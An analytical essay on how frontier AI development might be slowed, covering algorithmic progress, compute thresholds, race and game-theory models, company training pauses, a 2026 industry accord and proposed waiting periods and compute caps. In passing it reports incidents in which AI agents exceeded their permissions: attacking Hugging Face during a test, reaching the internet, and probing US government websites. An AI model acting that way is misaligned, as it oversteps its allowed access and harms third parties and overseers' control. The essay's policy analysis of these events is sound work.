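Algorithmic progress is the strongest force lowering the barriers to entry. It includes better network designs, data choices and training procedures. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition model, fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019, or a factor of about 1.7 a year.

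For recent language models the estimate of Ho and colleagues is about sixfold a year. They combined 1,324 test results from 179 models to give each model a capability score, C. Then they assumed that

C = k log F + b

where F is the number of training operations, k is how much capability extra compute buys, and b is the quality of the methods. To find k, they compared models of different sizes that Meta had trained in the same way, since any difference between those models should come from compute. That gave k = 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed score therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), which is about 6.

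This number is very uncertain. It depends on k, which comes from just three families of Meta's models, and the plausible range runs from no improvement to fiftyfold a year. The data also end in 2025, and progress has probably sped up since. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examined OpenAI's published figures on how well its models predict unseen text after the first stage of training. The error had been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the preceding years. Better methods and more compute can both reduce this error, so the estimate can't simply be multiplied by seven.

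Ho and colleagues also estimate that algorithmic progress would raise capability by about 0.3 units a year with training compute held fixed, more than half of the 0.55 units a year by which the frontier was rising. On these figures, a rule that froze the size of training runs and changed nothing else would slow progress by a little less than half.

A newcomer can match last year's best models with a sixth of the compute they required, or at even lower cost through distillation. But the leaders also have better methods, and far more compute to use them with. Algorithmic progress therefore helps newcomers reach a given level of ability much more than it helps them catch up with the best model. A slowdown meant to prevent a race for first place would still mainly concern the few leading companies. But algorithmic progress undermines a slowdown meant to keep every developer below a dangerous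 level of ability, because the number of developers able to reach that level keeps growing.

### What happens to a fixed compute threshold

A government could enforce a pause by forbidding any training run above a certain number of operations, most often proposed as 10²⁶. If the number of operations needed to train a given model falls sixfold each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations when the pause begins will take about 1.7 × 10²⁵ after one year and 2.8 × 10²⁴ after two. The table shows how many chips these runs would need and what they would cost, with the same assumptions about the H100 as before.

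| Time since the pause began | Operations for the same model | H100s for a 90-day run | Cost of renting them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10²⁶ | 32,000 | $140 million |
| 1 year | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 5,400 | $23 million |
| 2 years | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 900 | $4 million |

Inspectors could find a site with 32,000 of these chips because it is a large industrial facility, but 900 would fit in a corner of an ordinary data centre. Companies that obeyed the rule could also make progress. After two years, a legal run just under the threshold would be equivalent to one with 36 times as much compute when the pause began, and could produce a far better model than the one the rule was meant to prevent. To keep the same models out of reach, the government would have to cut the threshold to a sixth of its level each year, or by about 14% every month.

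Anthropic's disclosure suggests that a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs is already too high. Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, said that a threshold at that level would on its own miss some capable models, and that much recent improvement came from better algorithms, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Since June the company has proposed that regulation begin at 10²⁵. If algorithms improve sixfold a year, that tenfold cut would offset about 15 months of progress, after which the threshold would have to fall again. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes it trains models more efficiently than they do. He had some reason to advertise this efficiency, because Anthropic had sold shares to the public two weeks earlier. A lower threshold would also bring smaller competitors under the rules.

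*backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, described the disclosure as bad news for any international agreement that relies on checking compute. Vladimir Nesov replied that "most" Claude models may not include the strongest ones. He guessed that Claude Fable 5, a more capable model, had used about 3 × 10²⁶ operations, and that the new methods of 2026 cut the compute needed by a factor of three. If so, a developer would still need about 10²⁶ operations to match it, and a threshold at that level would only now be starting to fail for models of that class.

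The threshold's effect also depends on which stages of training it counts. After the first stage, developers use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and the training rewards what works. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, that predicted text about equally well after the first stage. They scored 127 and 149 on a general index of capability, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. A limit on the first stage alone would have treated the two models the same.

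### Whether discovering better methods needs compute too

The sixfold rate might not continue during a pause, because researchers need chips to test their ideas. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) go further in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, arguing that much of the apparent progress resulted from growing compute. An earlier study estimated that language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. When Gundlach and colleagues removed individual improvements from a small model and retrained it, they found that the improvements together accounted for less than a factor of ten.

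Most of the rest seems to come from methods that help more as models get larger. The clearest case is the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which replaced an older one called the LSTM. In experiments, the transformer's advantage grew from about 8 times to 29 times as the performance target rose. The transformer and a better rule for balancing model size against data made up 88% of the progress the experiments could account for, measured on a logarithmic scale. If this pattern holds, improvements found in large runs will be less useful to someone with 900 chips, and the last row of the table is too pessimistic. A pause that stopped training runs from growing would also stop these methods from becoming more useful.

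The largest models in the experiments had only 29 million parameters, so the conclusions about frontier models are extrapolations. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) reaches a similar result in theory. In an extreme case, better algorithms stop helping once the developer lacks the training compute to exploit them. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts the point but thinks its effect is small. He guesses that companies compare their methods every few months to a year, and that training runs don't grow enough in that time to inflate the estimates much. He asks companies to publish the measurements that would settle the question, such as how well the newest methods perform with last year's amount of compute.

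Whatever the answer, limits on research would slow things down more than a threshold on training alone. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model in which the speed of software progress is proportional to

labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

where labour includes work done by AI. If AI doubles the labour and research compute stays the same, progress speeds up by a factor of only 1.46. The model also shows what a cut would do. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, give the example of a company that reduces research on new capabilities from 66% of its compute to 20%. With labour unchanged, its progress would run at 58% of the old speed. If every developer did the same, sixfold progress a year would become about 2.8-fold, and what now takes 10²⁶ operations would take about 1.2 × 10²⁵ after two years, four times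 as much as without the cut. The exponents are rough guesses, but the calculation shows that even a severe cut in research would only delay the day when the threshold has to fall.

A threshold with no limit on research could even speed up the search for better methods, because companies would have spare chips from the large runs they had given up. Lorica notes that Anthropic has raised a similar concern about limits on the first stage of training.

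The cost of discovering a new method holds back only the company that discovers it. Once the method appears in a paper or a researcher takes it to a new employer, others can copy it and pay only for the training run. Plan A, a proposed international agreement that backslashN discusses, would have made new methods public on the assumption that inspectors could watch every group of computers large enough to use them. If 900 chips are enough, that assumption fails, and publishing the methods would help the developers whom inspectors could not see. Secrecy at the leading labs slows the spread of methods, which keeps competitors out and would also keep a compute threshold effective for longer.

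## How competition affects caution

The leading developers' models are only a few months apart, so a company that spends an extra half-year on testing may fall behind several others. Safety work also takes researchers, compute and time that could go into a better model. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, describe the possible result as a race to the bottom. One company cuts its precautions to get ahead, the others cut theirs to keep up, and they end up in about the same order with more dangerous products.

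Drug companies also gain by reaching the market first, but they don't usually abandon safety tests. Askell and colleagues think this is because regulators, courts and customers make them pay for much of the harm they cause. These pressures are weaker in AI. Customers can't easily judge how safe a model is, and the developer may not know either. The victims may be outsiders, as Hugging Face was in July 2026. A catastrophe could also cost more than any company or insurer could pay, and a company has little financial reason to worry about losses beyond what would bankrupt it.

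How much a company hurries also depends on what it gains by being first. In some industries latecomers did better than the pioneers, because they could copy the pioneers' research and avoid their mistakes. Askell and colleagues therefore present their analysis as a pessimistic case, in which being first brings at least a moderate advantage.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this worry mathematically. In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

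Every team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. If e = 0, the teams don't care who wins, and if e = 1, each considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The other important quantity, μ, measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. A weak team can overtake a strong one by dropping its precautions when μ is small, but rarely when μ is large.

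Armstrong and colleagues then look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own. Suppose that the teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. They all choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning in a rival's place is worth s × e to it, because the AI works with probability s and the team prefers its own success to a rival's by e. But the team would have won with probability 1/n anyway, and in those cases it has made a disaster more likely by ε. The gain and the loss balance when

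se/μ = 1/n, which gives s = μ/(en)

The risk of disaster is therefore 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least as large as en.

With two teams, e = 1 and μ = 1, each team chooses s = 1/2 and the risk is 50%. With five teams, s falls to 1/5 and the risk rises to 80%. Each of the five teams would win only a fifth of the time, so it has less to lose by making its own AI dangerous.

The results change if the teams know more. A team that knows only its own capability x chooses s = x/(en − e + 1), up to 1, so strong teams are careful and weak ones take risks. If all the teams' capabilities are public, the strongest team always wins, and its caution depends on its lead Δ over the team in second place. It chooses s = Δ/e, again up to 1, because if it were any more careful, the runner-up would find it worthwhile to take enough risk to overtake it.

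The table shows the risk of disaster in a hostile race where taking risks improves the odds of winning (e = 1, μ = 1) and in a less hostile race where skill matters much more (e = 0.5, μ = 5).

| What each team knows | Hostile race, 2 teams | Hostile race, 5 teams | Milder race, 2 teams | Milder race, 5 teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| Its own capability | 67% | 83% | 3% | 1.3% |
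| Everyone's capability | 67% | 83% | 10% | 22% |

More teams usually mean more risk, but not always. In the milder race, if teams know only their own capability, going from two teams to five cuts the risk by more than half, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. Information can also raise the risk, which is never lower when teams know their capabilities than when they know nothing.

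The frontier developers are closest to the case where everyone's capability is public. Anyone can test a released model, so each company knows roughly how far ahead or behind it is, although unreleased models hide part of the picture. In this case, additional competitors are dangerous because they make it more likely that somebody is just behind the leader. A slowdown requires companies to let others see what they are doing, but a leader that learns it has a close rival has more reason to hurry. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy also causes problems, because it makes it harder for teams to trust each other and reach an agreement.

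Nobody can measure e or μ for real companies, so the percentages are not forecasts. In the model, the race also ends, and only the winner can cause a disaster. But OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, when no company had won the race. Askell and colleagues point out that AI companies may instead be in a perpetual race, in which each tries to stay ahead. Companies would still have reason to hurry, but because they would face the same competitors repeatedly, they could reward or punish each other for past behavior.

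### Two games

Suppose that two companies, A and B, each choose between slowing down and racing. In the tables below, the first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's. The first table shows the prisoner's dilemma that Axios saw in the labs' position:

| Prisoner's dilemma | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows down | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

A gets one more point by racing, whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both therefore race and get 2 points each, although they would each have got 3 if neither had raced.

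In an assurance game, also called a stag hunt, each company does best if both slow down:

| Assurance game | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows down | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| A races | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

A still doesn't want to slow down alone. If it thinks B will slow down with probability p, slowing down is worth 4p + (1 − p) to A and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p). Slowing down is better if p is more than one half, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma racing is better whatever p is. Two companies with A's preferences will therefore slow down if they trust each other to do so, and race if they don't.

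Askell and colleagues list five things that make cooperation more likely: greater trust, a larger benefit when everyone is careful, a smaller loss for a company that is careful alone, a smaller gain for one that is reckless alone, and a worse outcome when everyone is reckless. Each changes a number in this calculation. For example, if a government took 1.5 points from any company that raced while the other slowed down, the payoff for racing alone in the prisoner's dilemma above would fall from 4 to 2.5, less than the 3 for slowing down together. The companies would then be in an assurance game, and each would slow down if it were more than two-thirds sure that the other would too. They could still compete in other ways, since cooperation here only means that each keeps up an acceptable standard of caution.

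Companies find it harder to trust one another when there are more of them. If one company that keeps racing is enough to ruin a joint slowdown, each of five companies has to rely on the other four. Even if each of those four is 80% likely to slow down, the chance that they all do is only 41%, assuming they decide independently.

Companies can cooperate more easily when they compete repeatedly. A company that breaks its word on one model can expect its competitors to retaliate on the next, which can give a repeated prisoner's dilemma the payoffs of an assurance game, where each company does best by cooperating if the others do. Recursive self-improvement could remove this deterrent by making a few months' lead permanent, so that a company that broke its word would not have to fear retaliation. A slowdown may therefore be hardest to maintain as recursive self-improvement approaches, which is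 when its supporters most want one.

### Which game the companies are in

Anthropic has described its own preferences as those of an assurance game. In *When AI builds itself*, published on 4 June 2026, the company said it expects that it would slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. But it thinks the incentive to cheat would be "enormous", because a company that secretly continued while the others paused could inherit the lead. Players face that temptation in a prisoner's dilemma, but verification would help in either game by giving an honest company reason to trust the others and making it harder for a dishonest one to race unnoticed.

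A company that makes a conditional promise gives up nothing until somebody meets the condition. The AI researcher Gary Marcus argued that Anthropic was preparing for its share sale and wanted people to discuss "an option they don't actually plan to take", as Outlook Business reported. David Sacks complained that the company warned of disaster and then raced ahead. In February, Anthropic had also dropped an earlier pledge to pause on its own, blaming a "collective action problem", according to Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge in the wake of the Pentagon's pressure*. A company in a prisoner's dilemma would behave this way, but so would a company in an assurance game that did not trust its competitors.

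The training halts that followed the July incidents are better evidence, because they delayed the companies' own work. Immediately after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped running its frontier models in research clusters on work that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It also paused reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks, as it explained in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Its engineers used the time to isolate the training environments and extend automatic monitoring, which adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers. OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold for longer and restarted it on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

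Anthropic paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks, as it disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. It also suspended outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and moved about 150 product engineers to teams working on security, reliability and privacy. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) adds that each reassigned team had to meet security targets before returning to its old work. Anthropic had restarted most of the training by the time it disclosed these measures at the end of August.

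On 14 August, Anthropic published a report arguing that it did not need to pause its most capable models as long as it followed its safeguards. An analyst quoted in Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) thought Anthropic would probably be the first to reach AGI (AI with human-level general ability) by carrying on while others slowed down. Four days later, OpenAI announced that it was holding back work anyway. Unless it had private information, OpenAI did not yet know that Anthropic had quietly paused some training too.

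OpenAI may have had good reasons to stop regardless of what Anthropic did. Another attack could have brought lawsuits, new rules or the loss of customers. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, said that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The halt also set OpenAI back little in the race, since two weeks is about a tenth of the gap between the best model and the tenth best in late 2025. The July halts look much like a manufacturer stopping its production line to repair a fault, which is not cooperation with its competitors.

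There have been more halts since. In late September, OpenAI stopped training its latest models after finding that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on US government websites. It said it expected to have to "hit pause" again as AI developed (Condon 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). On 30 November, Anthropic was reported to have put off pre-training its next model until at least January (Lotz 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). Pre-training is the first stage of building a model, so this delays a whole generation of models rather than some of the work on an existing one. Anthropic's decision is the strongest sign so far that a leading company will give up some time without waiting for its competitors to do the same.

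A company will evidently stop on its own for weeks, and perhaps for a month or two, if it has a specific problem to fix. Nobody has yet tested whether the companies would stop together for a year. OpenAI and Anthropic both say they want a joint slowdown, but Mark Zuckerberg opposed the employees' letter, and other companies have said less. One dissenter could be enough to prevent one. If company A would slow down as long as company B did (an assurance game), but B will race whatever A does (a prisoner's dilemma), A will race as well, and outsiders won't be able to tell from its behavior that it would have slowed down if B had.

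The companies' real preferences would become clear only if somebody gave them a way to check on each other and saw who refused to use it. Anthropic has called for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism" for coordinated pacing. The word "lawful" matters because antitrust law may forbid competitors to agree on such a mechanism by themselves. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee quoted in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026), also wants slowdowns to be predictable and verifiable rather than improvised by each company.

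### The race to the top

Competition might also make companies more careful. Amodei calls this the "Race to the Top" and says it was part of the reason for founding Anthropic. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes how it is supposed to work. A company publishes its safety methods, and others adopt them. It becomes known for a responsible practice, attracts good researchers because of it, and so pushes its competitors to adopt it too. When candidates accept a job at Anthropic because of such a practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says after a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists can have a similar effect.

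A company has more influence over its competitors if it is in the lead, but Amodei admits that taking the lead also speeds up the whole field. The theory is also convenient for Anthropic, because it gives a safety-minded company a reason to build the most powerful models it can. His account of the job candidates rests on his own word, so the claim needs other support.

The best support comes from the summer of 2026, when OpenAI set the example. After OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs for signs that Claude had reached the internet. It found and published three incidents, and urged other labs to do similar reviews. Meta soon disclosed breaches of its own, DIGIT reported. Anthropic also asked METR for an outside review, as OpenAI had already done. In September, OpenAI in turn followed Anthropic in promising access to outside evaluators.

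There is also some independent evidence about recruitment. OpenAI had recently lost its head of ethics, its head of safety systems and two other senior people who had led safety work, and Freedman's comment suggests that it had to show caution to keep more people from leaving. Nolan observed that the two companies seemed to be competing to look more attentive to safety without slowing down so much that customers left for a more capable model.

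However, OpenAI and Anthropic might have adopted similar safeguards without copying each other, because they had similar accidents within weeks and faced the same politicians and prospective shareholders. The reviews are better evidence of copying, because Anthropic says it began its own in response to OpenAI's disclosure, and it published embarrassing results. But a review is a much smaller sacrifice than a long delay, and the evidence on long delays is worse. When Anthropic gave up its pledge to pause alone, it blamed its competitors for not doing the same. Competition seems to spread precautions that a company can take while keeping its place, but nobody has shown that it spreads precautions that would make a company lose its lead.

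### One national project or several

If rivalry makes developers careless, a government could merge them. In the race model, a team with no rivals has no reason to take any risk. Some proposals would combine the Western developers in a single project, probably one that worked closely with the US government. In an essay, Davidson and Hadshar conclude that a single project would probably do more harm than good, though they are very unsure.

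Supporters of a single American AI project argue that it could allow more time for caution. American companies would no longer need to hurry for fear of one another, and by pooling their chips they might extend their lead over China. The project could then use part of that lead to slow down at the most dangerous stage, when AI systems are about to surpass people. It would also have fewer separate systems to protect from spies and could draw on the government's best security.

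Davidson and Hadshar doubt that these benefits would be as large as they seem. Teams inside the project could still compete with each other, and regulation might restrain separate companies almost as well. China might respond by merging its own developers and trying harder to steal the project's models. Stopping while ahead would also be difficult for a project that politicians had created to beat China.

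The race model gives some support to this last group of worries. With μ = 1, replacing five teams with low enmity (e = 0.4) with two national teams that see each other's success as a disaster (e = 1) raises the risk from 60% to 67% if everyone's capability is public. If nobody knows anyone's capability, the risk stays at 50%, because only the product of e and the number of teams (n) matters. A merger at home therefore makes a race safer only if it doesn't make the race abroad much more hostile. This comparison doesn't address whether the two governments could restrain that race by agreement.

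The main objection to a single project is that it would concentrate power. With no competitor, the project would have less reason to sell its best models, so the rest of the world might have to use much weaker ones. Fewer outsiders would have the skill to notice misconduct, such as someone giving a model a secret loyalty by training it to serve a particular person or group without anyone else knowing. Davidson and Hadshar fear that, in the worst case, a small group could use the project to seize control of the government. Rules could reduce these dangers, for instance by letting many companies adapt the project's models and sell access to them. But the people running the project could later ignore such rules, whereas separate companies have to keep competing to survive.

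As a partial compromise, AI Impacts' *Horizontal and Vertical Integration* recommends fewer companies at each stage of production, but different companies at different stages. If one firm made all the chips, another collected the data and a third trained the models, any of them could slow AI development by refusing to cooperate, because the others could not turn to a competitor. ASML already has this power over the makers of advanced chips. A vertically integrated company such as Google has fewer suppliers that could restrain it. A national project that took over the whole supply chain would have none, so its caution would depend entirely on the people in charge.

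The choice between a single project and several competing companies depends partly on how likely a disaster is if the companies keep competing. Davidson and Hadshar put the chance of catastrophe from AI systems that pursue their own goals at less than 10%, and say that a much higher figure might change their conclusion. They also assume that governments can regulate competition between American companies reasonably well, which President Trump's refusal in September to start "putting on brakes" makes less certain. On the other hand, several companies found dangerous faults in their tests that summer because one of them had published the faults it found, a prompt that a single project would not have had.

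## Ways to slow down, and what each needs from the market

Companies that want to slow down together must agree on what each will stop doing, and each needs a way to know that the others have stopped. They could limit the training of new models, the release of finished ones, the use of finished models in further research, or the computing power used for research. The choice largely determines how much a slowdown delays AI development and how much a company gains by not joining the slowdown.

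### Pausing when a model fails a test

The open letter of March 2023 called for an immediate six-month halt. Six months later, Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, proposed tying pauses to test results instead. Under their scheme, developers test frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as finding security flaws or helping to design biological weapons. When a model fails, its developer stops training it and any similar models, and withholds them from customers. It also restricts access to similar models already on the market and publishes no related research. The other developers then do the same with their own similar models. During the pause, the developer seals off the failed model, investigates why it failed and tries to make it safer. Work resumes once certain safety thresholds are met.

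Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of a coordinated pause, which differ mainly in what binds the companies. In the weakest, companies promise nothing, and one that carries on risks only public criticism. In the second, they sign a contract to pause if any of them finds a dangerous model, and one that broke it could be liable to the others. In the third, they all hire the same auditor, which tests every company's models and notifies the other companies when a model fails. In the fourth, a law requires both the tests and the pause, with a regulator to check compliance and fines for violations. A contract between competitors to stop work may break antitrust law, but a company that pauses without any agreement probably doesn't, according to *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025).

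A contract binds only the companies that sign it, so only a law can bind those that refuse, including start-ups that reach the frontier later. Alaga and Schuett suggest that publicity might put pressure on such companies once several competitors had stopped. Participants would also have to keep their frontier models closed, which a company that competes by giving its models away would be unlikely to accept.

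The scheme also doesn't specify how bad a result must be to count as a failure, or which models count as similar. A high threshold would keep pauses rare but might miss a dangerous model. The definition of "similar" would matter most to competitors, because a company whose rival failed a test would have good reason to argue that its own models were different.

When OpenAI and Anthropic halted some of their training in the summer of 2026, they followed several of these steps without any agreement. But each company decided for itself what to stop and when to start again, and neither had to tell the other.

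### Evaluators inside the companies

Amodei's essay of September 2026 set out three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, continuing access to its work, much like an employee's.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the speed of development, with help from their governments where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

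Amodei says the steps don't have to happen strictly in order. The embedded evaluators would check whether a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine its training methods as well as its finished models. Bank regulators sometimes post supervisors inside banks in the same way. By November, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators.

Evaluators give competitors a reason to believe a company that says it has slowed down, though they don't slow anything down by themselves. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) uses an economic model of two companies that reach a point beyond which further progress adds more danger than profit. Each would still like the other to stop first. But when one stops, the other follows as soon as it finds out, so a company that holds out gains only the progress it can make before it learns of the halt. The faster the companies can detect a halt,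 the less they overshoot the point where both should have stopped. Detection was slow that summer, when Anthropic disclosed its pause only after most of it was over.

The model assumes that both companies would rather stop than continue past the dangerous point, and evaluators can't create that preference. Evaluators must also be able to tell outsiders what they find, which may be difficult in a competitive market, as Anthropic's redactions to METR's October assessment showed. If one company refused to admit evaluators, the others would probably assume it was still racing. Amodei therefore wants governments to require evaluators at every frontier company.

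### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Zuckerberg for Meta, Musk for xAI, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman for OpenAI, and Jensen Huang for the chip maker Nvidia (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Trump has ordered federal agencies to use the term "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence".

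The accord describes four layers of control. A company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and make sure they don't hack into other systems. An internal team should check that this monitoring works, and an independent outside auditor should check it again. An independent committee of the board should receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards.

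None of this limits how fast a company may develop better models, and the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves, though the text allows for future laws. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start", while David Sacks treated the job as finished.

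The accord does show that nearly all the American frontier developers can sign the same document. Its signers include the five American developers with the most compute, among them Meta, whose chief executive had opposed the employees' letter in July. They probably signed because the accord didn't require any of them to slow down. An agreement that did would need the same signers and a penalty for breaking it.

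### The waiting period

Amodei asked for binding rules in November. In his second essay, Amodei proposed that American legislation should contain at least five elements:

1. Companies assess the risks each time they start training a new frontier model or using one internally, and publicly disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or organisations that they license, test frontier models.
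3. Every frontier company admits embedded evaluators.
4. A speed limit prevents full recursive self-improvement, in which models build their successors without human intervention or understanding.
5. The government paces the frontier more generally, above all by holding back models whose capabilities have outrun their safety.

These rules would be a minimum, and states could go further in most areas. Companies that followed them would still be liable for harm they caused through carelessness, as Amodei explains in passages quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

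Under the speed limit, a company that trained a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future frontier models. A government agency could make the wait much longer. The company could test or sell the model in the meantime. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which slows the reaction in a nuclear reactor.

Anthropic adopted a 14-day version as an experiment, and Amodei said the delay could grow over time (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, 2026). The pre-training run that Anthropic had put off until January would start at least six weeks late. Investors did not seem worried, since Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news (Parekh, *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, 2026).

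A waiting period is hard to check. Auditors have to account for all of a company's chips, because the company could run the new model on chips they don't know about. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, adds that they must also watch for work done elsewhere. A customer could buy access to the model, use it for AI research and pass the results back, or the company could do its own research with a competitor's latest model. A company not covered by the rule could immediately start using the newest models on the market, including those that their own developers must wait to use.

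### Why a short wait gains so little

The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress and wants to slow it down, has estimated how much time several measures would gain. The last estimate in the table is from Dean and Larsen, and the others are from Lifland's *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026).

| Measure | What would arrive later | Estimated delay |
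|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay of one pre-training run | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day waiting period | Full automation of AI research | 2 weeks |
| 14-day waiting period | Automation of nearly all office work | 4 weeks |
| 60–90-day waiting period | Full automation of AI research | 2 months |
| 60–90-day waiting period | Automation of nearly all office work | 3.5–5 months |
| Capability research limited to 15% of compute | Runaway recursive self-improvement | About a year |

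Full automation here means that a company would rather have AI researchers alone than the world's best human researchers without AI. The figures for the waiting periods and the pre-training delay are medians of very wide distributions. They rest on the group's forecast that, without a deliberate slowdown, full automation will probably come in 2027. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) bases that forecast partly on METR's findings at Anthropic. The calculation for the 60–90-day wait also assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Amodei's proposal covers only models with significantly greater capabilities, so it would gain less.

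A company doesn't stop its research during a waiting period. It carries on with its previous model, which is only slightly worse. Suppose that research runs at speed v₁ with the old model and v₂ with the new one, and that the wait lasts w days. The company loses w(v₂ − v₁) of work, which it can make up at the new speed, so the delay is

w(1 − v₁/v₂)

If each new model makes research 25% faster, a 60-day wait delays research by 12 days. Over five such models, the delay would total 60 days, or 14 days if each wait lasted 14 days. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show how 60-day waits could add no more than two months of delay over several generations. If a new model doubled the speed of research, a 60-day wait would delay it by 30 days. Waiting periods therefore become more effective as AI does more of the research, which helps explain why the estimated delays are longer for the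 later milestone. The formula also gives the advantage of an outsider that doesn't wait, which is small at first and grows as the delays do.

Delaying one pre-training run gains even less, because researchers can use the six weeks to find better methods and can run experiments on the chips they would have used for training. When the run starts, it produces a better model than it would have in November. Lifland calls the unused improvements a "software overhang". They could cause a sudden jump in capability once training resumes, and someone could steal them in the meantime.

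Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, looked further ahead, to superintelligence, and estimated that a 60-day wait would delay it by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37 days. They used the AI Futures Project's own model, so their result is not an independent check. They also pointed out that Amodei had hoped for "an extra year or two", far more than his proposal would provide.

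A longer wait would help, and in August the AI Futures Project suggested that companies should use only models at least nine months old for AI research. But the stricter the rule, the more a company gains by avoiding it. Because the ten best models are only a few months apart, a fairly weak developer outside the agreement could do its research with better models than the leaders were allowed to use.

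### Caps on research compute

A cap on research compute limits work that a waiting period doesn't restrict. Dean and Larsen propose that each company log every job on its chips and classify it as either research that makes models more capable or other work. An outside auditor would check the totals, and the company would publish them, perhaps every two weeks. In their example, most of the compute taken from capability research goes to customers, whose share of compute rises from 19% to 51%. The cap would apply regardless of the latest test results, until governments agreed on something more durable.

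The economic model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) assumes that the pace of research rises with the square root of research compute. Under that assumption, if a company cut capability research from 64% of its compute to 15%, a competitor with the same number of chips and no cap would progress about twice as fast as the capped company. One large company that didn't take part could therefore undermine a cap much more than it could undermine a 60-day wait.

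The model also assumes that a company's compute doubles every six months. At that rate, 15% of its compute after about a year would equal 64% of its compute at the start. A cap meant to keep research slow for longer than that would have to be lowered repeatedly.

Companies would probably find a cap easier than a halt, because they could earn money with the chips they took off research. They would need to find enough customers, which might be harder for OpenAI than for Anthropic.

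The cap also gives companies a reason to disguise capability research. Dean and Larsen think that their basic method could not withstand this pressure, but that stronger auditing could hold the error to about 6%. An earlier proposal in *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) would make cheating less attractive. Companies would have to use at least 70% of their compute for customers and 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for everything else. They would also have to publish nearly all the code and results of the safety research, so any capability advances hidden there would help their competitors too.

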